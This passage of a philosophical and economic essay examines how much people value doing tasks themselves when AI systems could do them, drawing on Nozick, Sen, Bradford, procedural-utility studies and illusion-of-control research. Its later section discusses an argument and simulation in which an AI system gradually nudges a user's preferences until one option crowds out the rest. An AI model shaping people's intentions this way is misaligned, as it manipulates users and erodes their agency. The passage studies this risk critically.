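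In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick adds that a connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters. He says this desire includes wanting to actually make choices, and to make them freely. If he is right, the woman has the kind of reason that Broome's rule requires before a designer may treat her book and the system's identical book as different outcomes. But Nozick relies on the reader's judgement here, so the source of that judgement matters.

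Most people say they would refuse the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives refusal rates of 84 per cent from a 2014 study by Dan Weijers and 71 per cent from a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe de Brigard doubts that they refuse because they value reality. He reversed the case, asking people to imagine being told that their whole life so far had, by mistake, been a computer program, and to say whether they would want to be unplugged. People who value reality should want to leave, but The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that only 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about the life awaiting them. The figure fell to 13 per cent when that life was in a prison, and people split evenly when it was the life of a rich artist in Monaco. De Brigard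 concludes that people are attached to the life they already have, real or not, which psychologists call status quo bias.

His results weaken Nozick's case without overturning it. Attachment to the status quo does not explain why about half the participants would have left the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Those who stayed may also have wanted to keep their friends and families, which is a good reason rather than a bias. Philosophers cannot simply trust their own reactions over everyone else's either, because *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the claim that experts are immune to such biases. It also mentions that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it.

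However, De Brigard's test concerns reality much more than agency. Nozick remarks that a person in his tank would make no choices, but someone who learns that her life has been a simulation will probably still believe that she chose her career and made her own friends. She can therefore stay without giving up her own part in anything. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users build their simulated houses themselves, and they may care much more about who designed a house than about whether it is made of bricks. Unlike De Brigard's reversed case, a test of agency would offer people the result machine, with a real book and real friends but no part in producing the book.

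### Reaching a goal and having it reached

In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen distinguishes two ways of judging how a person's life is going: by her well-being, and by how far she can advance the goals and commitments she has reason to value, whatever they are. He calls the second the agency aspect. He assumes that people have goals besides their own well-being and that pursuing those goals can leave them worse off. A woman who spends her savings and her evenings reopening a village school may succeed completely and end up poor and exhausted. A measure of well-being alone cannot describe both her success and what happened to her well-being.

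Sen's distinction counts against an AI system that scores only how well off its user is. But it gives less support than the word "agency" suggests to the view that people value doing things themselves. If the woman's goal is for the village to have a school, an AI system that gets the school reopened advances her goal as well as she could have by getting it reopened herself. An outcome-based objective can score her goals instead of her well-being.

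Sen's lectures even contain an argument for delegation. He distinguishes control over a decision from effective power, which a person has when things go as she would choose, even if somebody else makes the decisions. He argues that modern societies are too complicated for everyone to control every decision directly, and that a person still has an important kind of freedom when her wishes guide those who do. An AI system that reliably did what she would have chosen would give her a great deal of effective power, even though she would do very little herself.

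Sen came closer to the wish to do it oneself in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), where he distinguished between a person wanting something to happen and wanting to bring it about or take an active part in it. Someone may want her country to become independent and also want to help free it. Independence won entirely by others would satisfy only the first wish. Sen shows that wanting to take part is a coherent goal, distinct from both well-being and the result, but he does not establish how many people have this goal or how much they would give up for it.

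### Achievement and the effort it takes

Gwen Bradford suggests why a person might have good reason to do something the hard way. In *Achievement* (2015), she analyses an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person must competently cause. By "difficult", Bradford means that the process takes enough intense effort. Competence requires the person to understand what she is doing well enough that her success isn't a fluke. A woman who presses a button until the system happens to produce a moving chapter has not competently caused that chapter, even if it takes her many evenings.

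On this account, the value of achievement rests on the perfectionist premise that it is good in itself for people to exercise their characteristic capacities well. For Bradford, these include the will, which people exercise in difficult work, and reason, which they exercise in doing it competently. An achievement may therefore be valuable even if its product is worthless. Climbing to a summit, for example, can be a great achievement even though the climber could have driven there.

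If Bradford is right, two identical books can differ in value because only one of them is somebody's achievement. Her account also raises a problem for the record *w* of who wrote the book. In the family-history example, suppose the 6 points the woman places on writing the book herself come entirely from its difficulty, at 2 points for each point of effort. The system then offers to organise her material and plan every chapter. She would still write each sentence, but her effort would fall from 3 to 1.

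| | She works alone | The system plans, she writes |
|---|---|---|
| The book | 8 | 8 |
| Her effort | −3 | −1 |
| Value of the achievement | +6 | +2 |
| True value to her | 11 | 9 |
| Score with a fixed 6 for authorship | 11 | 13 |

A designer who gives her a fixed 6 for being the author will count the help as an improvement of 2, when it is actually a loss of 2. She would even have been better off letting the system write the whole book, which is worth 10 to her. An objective that includes achievement therefore has to depend on how hard the work was for her as well as who did it.

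These numbers also imply something hardly anybody would want. If each further point of effort burdens her by 1 and benefits her by 2, the system should hide her great-grandfather's letters so that she has to search for them. The natural reply is that achievement is one good among several and that its value levels off. Searching for the letters takes time she could have spent on the writing, which uses more of her judgement. This is reasonable, but it means that difficulty alone is a poor guide to which tasks she would want to keep. People happily use washing machines and still knead bread by hand, and Bradford's account does not predict which chores they will give up.

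### Games and obstacles people choose

Games separate the value of the activity from the value of the result more cleanly than work does, because the result of a game, such as a golf ball in a hole, usually has no use. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his analysis, a game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the rules (in golf, getting the ball into the hole). The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and the players accept them because doing so makes the activity possible. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole and dropped it in would reach the goal sooner but would not be playing golf.

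An objective that scores only the position of the ball favors shortcuts the golfer has agreed not to take. Requiring the result to be reached within the rules doesn't solve the problem, because an AI system could tell a chess player every move, and the player would then reach checkmate by legal moves without having thought of any of them.

Suits also imagined a Utopia in which machines meet everyone's needs. One inhabitant, John Striver, decides to build a house because he wants something to do. He could have had a house without effort, so his carpentry is a game in Suits's sense. The same would be true of a woman who wrote her family history for the challenge when an AI system could have produced it. But the Grasshopper, the book's hero, fears that people would find their lives not worth living if they came to believe they were only playing games. This raises a serious doubt about the view,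 because Striver gets the challenge of building but nobody needs his house, and some people who want to do things themselves may want most of all for their work to be needed.

C. Thi Nguyen develops the argument in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes achievement play, in which a person plays because she wants to win, from striving play, in which she adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. People ordinarily choose means for the sake of ends, whereas a striving player chooses an end for the sake of the means. To show that striving play exists, Nguyen points to what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players stretch across a mat of coloured spots until they fall over. Falling over is the best part, but it is funny only if everyone is trying to stay up, so the players must really try to win even though winning isn't why they play.

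This makes it harder for an assistant to work out what people want. During a game, a striving player sincerely wants to win and will say so. An assistant that helps her win serves the goal she has adopted but undermines her reason for adopting it. She might turn down a strategy guide that would improve her results, because it would make her evenings with an evenly matched opponent dull.

A sceptic would reply that she plays chess for enjoyment, which an outcome-based objective can score. This is often right. If she would accept another absorbing game that pleased her just as much, she does not need chess in particular. But the substitute must also challenge her, because a system cannot give her the pleasure of working out a move by telling her the move. Even a system that scores only her enjoyment therefore has reason to leave her some real obstacles, unless it can produce the same feeling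 another way. Whether she would mind that is the question raised by Nozick's experience machine.

### Procedural utility

Economists call this view procedural utility. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) defines the term as the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes that contribute to a positive sense of self. These processes do this by meeting people's needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others, which the paper takes from self-determination theory in psychology.

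Two of these economists set out three sources of procedural utility in a later paper, Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*:

- **Institutions:** people may value a market for the freedom of choice it gives them, or a democracy for treating them as equals.
- **Activities:** people may like doing something for its own sake, as some gamblers do.
- **Treatment by others:** people may mind a harmful act more when they think that the person meant harm.

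Frey and Stutzer also describe someone who would rather make a decision herself than delegate it, even though she expects a worse result on average. The woman who accepts a book worth 8 instead of one worth 10 makes the same trade.

Frey, Benz and Stutzer accept that anything that gives people well-being can be called an outcome, but they point out that economists usually use the word to mean instrumental results, often income. A separate name for other sources of well-being helps researchers notice what economists' models leave out. Similarly, economists could always have counted the cost of making a deal as an ordinary cost, but they explained more once they called it a transaction cost.

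A more worrying objection is that the idea can explain anything. Benz and Stutzer (2003) admit in *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?* that one can invent a "procedural good" to explain any puzzling choice after the fact. They propose to predict in advance when procedural utility should be higher, and to measure it by asking people how satisfied they are instead of inferring it from their choices. Their test uses a 1998 survey of British workplaces, with 22,622 employees in the final sample. They predicted that employees who were more often able to express their views on pay would be more satisfied with their pay than others with the same pay for similar work, and the data supported this. Because the prediction could have failed, the test answers the objection.

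However, satisfaction surveys measure how people feel, and a person in Nozick's tank would presumably report complete satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer describe the benefit of political rights as a feeling of self-determination and influence, which sham participation could also give. The surveys can show that processes affect well-being, but showing that people want real self-determination and influence also requires arguments like Nozick's.

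### Political rights in the Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons give their citizens different powers to propose laws and to challenge laws and public spending in referendums, which offers a way to separate the effects of a process from those of its results. Frey and Stutzer scored these powers from 1 to 6, based on criteria such as how many signatures a campaign needs and how long it has to collect them. Scores ranged from 1.75 in Geneva to 5.69 in Basel-Landschaft. They combined the scores with interviews from 1992 to 1994 in which 6,124 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale.

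Foreigners use the same schools and roads as citizens in their canton, but they cannot vote. Frey and Stutzer reasoned that if strong rights benefited people only through results, such as better schools or roads, both groups should be equally more satisfied in cantons with strong rights. Any extra gain for citizens would then be procedural utility.

| Average life satisfaction | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
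|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |

The extra gain of 0.25 points has a standard error of 0.13, so the 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to about 0.5. The result is similar in a model that also controls for age, health, income, language and other characteristics. Each further point on the index goes with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who are completely satisfied with life. The rise is 2.3 points smaller for foreigners, from which Frey and Stutzer conclude that about two thirds of the benefit comes from the process. Between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft, the procedural part of the difference is about 9 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points between the lowest and highest income groups. But the difference between citizens and foreigners, on which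 this conclusion depends, is again not significant at the 5 per cent level.

The calculation assumes that citizens and foreigners benefit equally from the results of direct democracy. Frey and Stutzer defend this assumption by noting that the national government sets most of the rules on foreigners' economic rights, and that earlier research found little sign of Swiss majorities oppressing minorities. But results can favour citizens without any oppression, because only citizens vote. Frey and Stutzer cite evidence that direct democracy brings policy closer to what residents want. If foreigners want different things from voters, such policies will please citizens more, and the gap between the two groups will widen for reasons unrelated to the process. The raw figures also fit this explanation, since foreigners show no gain from living in cantons with strong rights.

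Having rights also appeared to matter more than using them. In their working paper *Beyond Bentham*, Frey and Stutzer (2001) suggested that a right to vote may give people a lasting sense of self-determination, while voting affects them only briefly. To test this, the 2004 study added each canton's average turnout in 45 national ballots to its model. Turnout had no detectable relation to satisfaction, either for citizens compared with foreigners or for residents in general. The extra benefit of rights for citizens remained, and in this version of the model it was significant at the 5 per cent level. The number of ballots a canton held produced no detectable procedural benefit either.

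If this finding holds up, it suggests that someone could gain from being able to overrule an AI system even if she never did so, while being asked to approve every paragraph might only add work. It would also give some support to the preference of the woman in the dinghy, who wanted her arrival to depend on her.

But the evidence against a benefit from actual participation is weak. The study used a canton's turnout and did not record whether the person answering the survey had voted. Frey and Stutzer also point out that people who get something out of voting will vote and others will stay at home, so both groups may be equally satisfied even though the voters benefit from taking part. Voting is also an unusual form of participation because one vote among many thousands almost never changes the result, whereas a woman who writes a chapter of her family history determines every sentence in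 it.

### The job satisfaction of the self-employed

In *Being independent raises happiness at work*, Benz and Frey (2004) compared self-employed people with employees in three national surveys. The self-employed were more satisfied with their jobs by about 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale in West Germany, 0.4 points on the same scale in Switzerland, and 0.2 points on a 1-to-7 scale in Britain. Differences in income, hours, occupation and industry did not account for this. Benz and Frey cite other research showing that the self-employed earn less on average, so higher pay is an unlikely explanation.

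To check whether cheerful people are just more likely to start businesses, Benz and Frey followed the same people over time in West Germany and Britain. Those who became self-employed and stayed so gained about 0.4 points in job satisfaction in both countries, while employees who moved to a new firm gained 0.14 in West Germany and 0.07 in Britain. However, this comparison favours people whom self-employment suited, because it leaves out those who gave it up. People who gave it up and remained employees were, if anything, slightly happier afterwards. Benz and Frey accept that their results do not show that self-employment would make a randomly chosen employee happier.

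Benz and Frey then asked why the self-employed were happier, using a 1997 survey of 23 countries in which workers rated several aspects of their jobs. If independence explains the difference, the difference should disappear among people who say they can work equally independently. When Benz and Frey included ratings of independence, the coefficient for self-employment fell from 0.54 to 0.05 in Western Europe and from 0.41 to zero in Eastern Europe. Including workers' ratings of their income left the West European figure almost unchanged. Independence explained less elsewhere. Among Israeli Jews, for example, the coefficient fell only from 1.00 to 0.69. In *Being Independent Is a Great Thing*, Frey and Benz (2003) also found a pattern consistent with employees being less satisfied the larger the hierarchy they work in.

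Interest in the work also explains much of the difference. In North America, controlling for ratings of how interesting the job was reduced the coefficient from 0.47 to 0.13, slightly more than controlling for ratings of independence did. *The value of doing what you like* (Benz and Frey, 2008), the published version, cites both as explanations. But people may value interesting work mostly because they enjoy it, rather than because they are in charge. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because liking a job may lead someone to rate it as more independent and more interesting.

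The benefit may not extend to the rest of life. Binder and Coad (2014) caution that the evidence that the self-employed are happier with their lives is considerably weaker than the evidence that they are happier with their work. In Frey and Stutzer's Swiss survey, for example, the self-employed were not significantly more satisfied with life than employees. Independence at work may be worth having but also bring enough worry to cancel the gain.

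### Participation, the right to decide and difficulty

These arguments support different preferences, which place different demands on an AI system. The table applies each of them to the family history.

| Argument or evidence | What it supports | Could the system write the whole book? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's result machine | Participation | No, even if the book were identical to hers |
| Sen's agency aspect (1985) | Having one's goals advanced | Yes, if she only wants the book to exist |
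| Sen on one's own efforts (1992) | Participation | No, but she could share the work |
| Bradford on achievement | Difficulty, with competent participation | No, and it should not make the writing too easy |
| Suits and Nguyen on games | Difficulty that a person chooses | No, unless she would enjoy another challenge as much |
| Frey and Stutzer on Swiss rights | The right to decide | Yes, if she could overrule it |
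| Benz and Frey on self-employment | The right to decide how one works, and interesting work | Only if she wanted to give up the writing |

The case for participation and difficulty rests mainly on judgements about imagined cases, while the survey evidence is mostly about the right to decide. A designer therefore can't cite the Swiss study as a reason to leave the woman half the chapters, or Bradford as a reason to give her a veto. The demands can also conflict. If she wants to make the final decisions, the system should bring her the hard ones about what to include and take over the rest. If she wants to have written the book, it should leave her some chapters, even if they are easy ones. If she wants the difficulty, it should handle the scanning and the page numbers and withhold its suggestions about the hardest chapter until she asks.

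## The view that people want control only as a means or by mistake

A sceptic can accept that the woman wants to write her family history herself and still doubt that the writing has any value to her apart from its results. She may fear that the system will write a book she doesn't want, or think she writes better than she does. She may want only to feel like the author, or she may not be used to a machine that writes. Each explanation can be true without the others. If together they cover every case, a designer can leave the 6 points for authorship out of the objective and work on making the system trustworthy, accurate and familiar.

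### Control as insurance

Economists can explain why a boss keeps control over a subordinate without supposing that she likes being in control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent are choosing a project, and each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. Four numbers matter to the principal:

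- *B* is the value to her of her favourite project.
- α is the share of *B* that she can expect from the agent's favourite. It equals 1 when their interests coincide.
- *E* is the chance that she finds out what the projects are worth.
- *e* is the chance that the agent does.

If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, so she expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. If she gives the right away, the agent picks his favourite when he is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion, so she expects *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. Leaving aside any change in how hard each of them looks, the right to decide is worth the difference:

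*E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*.

Suppose the best version of the family history is worth 10 to the woman and the version the system would choose is worth 8, so α is 0.8. She has an even chance of knowing which version she would like best, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of finding the one it would choose. Her right to overrule the system is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.9. It would be worth nothing if α were 1, because both versions would be worth the same to her, or if she never knew enough to object, because she would approve whatever the system proposed.

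On this account, a reluctance to delegate to AI systems may be ordinary prudence. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, notes that a company using a commercial AI system for advice cannot change the values that the vendor trained into it. He compared one model before and after that training and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. His scenarios concern business decisions, but a family historian could have the same trouble with a system that keeps softening its portrayal of her grandfather.

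The insurance account explains why people want a veto much better than it explains why they want to take part. An author who only wanted to guard against a bad book could read the system's drafts and send them back, which is much less work than writing every word herself. The account also has trouble with the case in which the system would write exactly the book she would have written, since there is then nothing to insure against. A defender can answer that people carry their usual distrust into imagined cases, where it no longer applies.

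The best reply is that something people first want as a means can become an end. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy in the 1930s, and gave the example of a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, later became a rich banker, and still longed for the sea. The longing began as a by-product of needing wages, but it would be odd to tell the banker that he only wants wages. The change can also go badly, as it does for misers, who come to want money for itself and are worse off for it. So the history of a preference matters little. It matters more whether the woman still wants to write the book once she understands that her original reason has gone.

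### Mistakes about skill and luck

Overconfidence can lead to the same choice as a preference for agency. Suppose the woman places no value on being the author, and that delegating the book would be worth 10 to her, while writing it herself would be worth 5 after subtracting the effort. If she wrongly expects her own book to be worth 14, she expects 11 after subtracting 3 for the effort, so she writes it. A woman who judged her book correctly but valued being its author at 6 would also expect 11 and make the same choice.

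The best-known evidence for such mistakes comes from games of chance, where skill has no effect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her most famous experiment, in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets picturing football players. Some chose their ticket, and others received one that matched another person's choice. When Langer offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96.

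The choosers may have asked a high price without misjudging the odds. They may have liked the player on the card, or dreaded seeing the ticket win after they had sold it. Clark and Wohl add that people may value a win more when they brought it about themselves. If so, Langer's result would be evidence for the preference that the sceptic is trying to explain away.

Later researchers had trouble finding the illusion of control. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues reporting four failed attempts to replicate this research. In *Click'n'Roll* (2016), Filippin and Crosetto used real money and separated control over which lottery to play from control over how the uncertainty resolves. They found no illusion in either case. There are contrary results. In *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), for example, having a choice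 raised people's perceived chance of winning.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the largest investigation, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. In most of them, people who chose their own lottery numbers were no more confident and bet no more than people who received random ones. In one experiment, some participants faced six numbers with equal chances of winning, and they bet 18 cents whether or not they chose their number. Others faced numbers whose chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. In that group, those who chose bet 25 cents and the rest bet 20, so the measure could detect an effect when choosing really helped.

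In a few experiments, people who chose did rate their chances slightly higher. With three boxes, one of which held a prize, choosers gave their own box a 35.6 per cent chance, and those assigned a box gave theirs 32.1 per cent. But when Klusowski and colleagues asked people before any box was selected, between a quarter and a third already thought some boxes were likelier than others, despite being told otherwise. These people pick the box they favour when they can, so choosing seems to cause a belief they already held. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the test with 3,064 people and found such beliefs in 20.7 per cent of those asked beforehand, 22.2 per cent of those assigned a box and 22.0 per cent of those who chose one.

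These results weaken the claim that people want control by mistake, but support the claim that they want it as a means. Klusowski and colleagues conclude that choice simply lets people get what they want. In one of their studies, participants could pick one of four identical-looking chocolates or have one picked for them at random, and 69 per cent preferred the random pick. This is some evidence against a general taste for choosing, but weak evidence about the family history, because picking one of four identical-looking chocolates doesn't express anything about the person who picks.

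The experiments also did not test two kinds of error. The first comes from involvement, which Langer had studied but Klusowski and colleagues did not. In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned their lottery numbers over several days and others all at once. When she offered a swap for a ticket with plainly better odds, 64 per cent of the first group kept their original ticket, against 32 per cent of the second. The other error is overconfidence where skill does count, which is the mistake a proud writer is most likely to make. Clark and Wohl note that poker and sports bettors overestimate their skill, as do stock traders.

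Mistakes can also make people delegate too much. In *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery*, participants who let somebody else pick their lottery numbers preferred a person who seemed competent as a financial adviser, although competence doesn't help in a lottery. A designer who corrects people's beliefs should therefore expect some people to take back tasks they had delegated.

### The feeling without the fact

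Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. If this experience is what people want, an AI system could supply it while doing nearly all the work.

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage. People felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when they were unaided. The feeling began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90 per cent of the error, and under full automation it fell below the unaided level. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to maintain the feeling. However, in a flight simulator study that they describe, people felt less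 control with each step that the computer took over. The results may differ because the joystick users kept moving throughout, whereas the pilots handed over whole stages of the task, beginning with the decision about where to turn.

People can benefit from believing they have control even when they don't. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that they believed would reduce the gas panicked less, although the dial had no effect. A less benign example is the button on some slot machines that stops the reels after the machine has already determined the result. Many gamblers who win after pressing it feel strongly that they caused the win.

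One reply is that people value the feeling of control because they believe they really have control. The patient was glad of the dial because she thought it worked, and a writer will feel cheated if she discovers that the system has replaced all her chapters. The sceptic can answer that the discovery upsets her because it ends the feeling. A better test would keep the feeling and remove the belief. That may be possible, because Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which computer assistance increased people's sense of control even though the experimenters had told them about it. Suppose a system could make the writer feel like the author of every page while she knew she had written none of them. If the feeling were all she wanted, she should be satisfied. It seems more likely that she would find it unpleasant, like a vivid memory of a holiday she knows she never took. As with the experience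 machine, this is a judgement about an imagined case, and nobody has run the experiment with anything as personal as a family history.

### Getting used to a substitute

Few people who own a washing machine miss scrubbing shirts. Someone attached to washing by hand might have said that a machine could never do it properly, but the attachment would have faded after a month of clean shirts. The sceptic expects people's attachment to doing their own writing, planning and much else to fade in the same way once AI systems do these things well.

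*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) provides some laboratory support for a link between reliability and acceptance. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on half the trials a computer made the choice for them. They found the most reliable systems the most acceptable. However, each person spent only about four hours on the task, and it was not one that people have a long-standing attachment to doing. The study shows that people accept a system more readily when it works well, but not that they stop wanting to do things themselves.

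The evidence from household machines is also mixed, because some people still knead their own bread long after good substitutes became familiar. The sceptic is probably right about chores and wrong about activities like baking. People who use washing machines still decide what to wash and when, so their use is evidence that people will give up labour, but not that they will give up decisions.

Even where an attachment fades, the sceptic needs to show that it was never worth having. A woman who no longer wants to write may have discovered that writing was a chore, or she may have lost the skill or stopped imagining herself as someone who writes. It helps to ask people who can still do the task well and who also know the substitute well, since they can compare the two.

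### Delegating as a way of exercising agency

Handing over a task is still a choice, and often a good one. Aghion and Tirole observe that a firm's accounts don't price the boss's time and attention, so a project she runs herself should have to meet a higher standard than one she delegates. The family-history example also leaves out the woman's time and attention. Suppose delegating the book would free her winter to restore a boat, which would be worth 4 to her after subtracting her effort. Delegating would then be worth 14 in total, and writing the book herself would be the better choice only if being the author were worth more than 9 to her, instead of more than 5.

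Self-determination theory supports this argument up to a point. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed the theory, define autonomy as endorsing what one does, and they distinguish it from independence, or not relying on others. A woman who gladly lets an AI system write her book can be fully autonomous, while her cousin, who writes every word of his own because the family has shamed him into it, is much less so. An AI system that insisted on people doing part of the work would therefore reduce their autonomy whenever they didn't want to do it.

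But competence is another need in their theory, and a person who delegated everything would have few occasions for it. The theory also counts autonomy itself as a basic need, which fits badly with the claim that people want it only for what it brings. Under this theory, a designer should respect willing delegation, but it doesn't follow that every wish to do something oneself is really a wish for something else.

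People who get others to act may also feel less like agents. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which people felt less agency over an action when they coerced someone else into it than when they acted themselves. However, coercing someone is quite unlike asking for help with a book, and the research measured only the feeling of agency.

A more serious problem is that the argument relies on the desire to do things oneself, which it is supposed to explain away. The woman delegates the book because she would rather restore the boat. If the system could restore the boat as well, by the same reasoning she would have to delegate that too, along with everything else she might do that winter. Freeing time for her own projects is valuable only if she wants to do some of them herself. The argument shows that people have to choose where to spend their effort, but they can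 still value that effort for its own sake.

### What the view predicts

If people want control only to protect themselves from a delegate whose interests differ from theirs, they should pay nothing for it when they know their interests match. If they also want it because of mistaken beliefs, they should pay less as their beliefs become more accurate. Someone who values acting for herself would still pay something, and economists such as Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The control premium*, set out to measure this remaining amount. The fuller-description view is compatible with any of these results, because it can assign any value to authorship, including zero.

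The price should also fall as the substitute becomes more reliable, provided that "reliable" means likely to deliver what the person would have chosen. Greater skill alone can make a veto more valuable. In the insurance example, when the system's chance of finding the version it would choose rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the value of the right to overrule it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because a system whose aims differ from the person's will select that version more often. If an experiment improved the delegate's skill without matching its aims to the person's, the price could therefore rise, and the sceptic could easily explain why.

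The claim that people want only to feel in control needs a separate test. Such people might pay for control even if they had a perfect delegate and accurate beliefs about the odds, so their willingness to pay wouldn't refute the claim. But the claim predicts that they would pay nothing extra for real control if they could have the same feeling without it. The claim about familiarity predicts that people will pay less for control as they gain experience with a substitute, even if its reliability hasn't changed.

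Participants may not believe that these conditions hold just because they are told so. Klusowski and colleagues told participants that the boxes had equal chances, but up to a third still reported unequal chances. Participants who are told that a delegate shares their interests will probably have similar doubts, so an experimenter has to measure what they believe before treating whatever they still give up to keep control as evidence that they want control for its own sake.

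## The view that AI systems should protect human agency as a goal of its own

So far, the right division of labour has depended on how much the woman values being the author of her family history. But a system she consults every day will also influence how much she values it, and the fourth view starts from this worry. Its supporters want designers to protect people's agency directly rather than rely on each person's present wishes to protect it.

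### Serving intentions and shaping them

Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew make the case in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Their target is intent alignment, the aim of building AI systems that do what people intend. They argue that such a system will erode human agency even if it understands the intention perfectly, tells the truth and seeks no power for itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

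1. People's intentions have causes, and the AI systems they deal with are among them.
2. A system that has to satisfy intentions can either meet them or make them easier to meet, and the second is often less work.
3. People won't reliably notice, because an intention feels like their own whatever caused it.
4. A system scored on satisfying intentions will therefore tend to simplify them, unless its objective separately penalises the loss of agency.

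The first premise is hard to deny. To support the third, Mitelut and colleagues cite research into how the brain distinguishes its own actions from other events. According to a leading theory, the brain predicts what an action will do, and a person feels in control when the prediction matches what she senses. This mechanism can detect whether she moved her own arm, but not whether somebody else gave her the idea. However, the evidence concerns only the feeling of control. People also learn about manipulation from friends and the news, and they pass laws against it. The paper itself cites proposed legislation against designs that steer users into unwilling decisions about their personal data.

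The second premise depends on what the designer scores. If the score is the woman's satisfaction when the work is over, a moving chapter about her grandmother raises it, but so does persuading her that a list of dates will do. If the score is instead how well the result meets the wishes she had at the start, persuading her doesn't raise it. A system held to her first wishes would, however, ignore any good reasons she later found for changing them. Still, the example shows that only some objectives carry a danger of simplifying people. Mitelut and colleagues hold that optimisation must simplify people, but their premises don't establish that.

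Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the reply that anyone who asks for a cure for cancer also intends to keep control of her life, so a system serving her full intention would already protect her agency. They answer that the system would have to infer this complicated requirement from indirect signs, and that human judges won't penalize losses of agency they don't notice. A defender of fuller descriptions could accept all of this and add agency to the outcome, but would derive its weight from the person, whereas Mitelut and colleagues want the designer to set it beforehand.

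### A simulated nudge

The paper supports its argument with small simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good on average. When her valuations drift at random, she keeps using all four. The next simulation adds an AI system that recommends whichever option it predicts she will value most and slightly raises her valuation of it. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 choices one option crowds out the rest, because random pushes tend to cancel while the nudges keep favouring whichever option is already ahead. This still happens, though less strongly, if the system has only her original valuations. When the programmers put a hard limit on how far the system can move a valuation, no option crowds out the others.

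The simulation shows that a small, steady influence can add up, but not that an AI system would discover such influence for itself, because the programmers wrote the nudge in. The simulated person also collects more reward with the AI system than without it, and she is better off by her new valuations. The two sides disagree about whether she has lost anything.

As a remedy, they propose that the system maximise the sum of two terms, the approval it expects from the person and a measure of her future agency. To calculate the second term, they list her goals, give each a value based on how much it would add to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it, and add up the values. A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another, so they apply a penalty factor ζ to any goal whose value falls.

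As written, the penalty has no effect in the case it was meant for. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 4 each, and an action would raise the first to 10 and destroy the second. The plain sum rises from 8 to 10. With the penalty it is 10 + ζ × 0, which is still 10 for any finite ζ. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would work better. With a multiple of 2, the action scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, which is below the original 8, so the system leaves her goals alone.

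Mitelut and colleagues offer only a high-level framework, and they accept that nobody could compute its effects on everyone's goals. They suggest checking a system's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical substitute. Such a check might stop a system from helping a government silence its critics, but it would not address whether a woman writes her own book.

### Empowerment in bits

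A more general way of measuring agency comes from Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who in 2005 proposed a quantity they called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is what the person does and *S*′ is a later state. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; the toss of a fair coin has one bit. The first *H* is the uncertainty about the later state before we know what she does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference measures how much her actions determine the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over every way she might choose among her actions, so it depends on what she could do rather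 than what she usually does.

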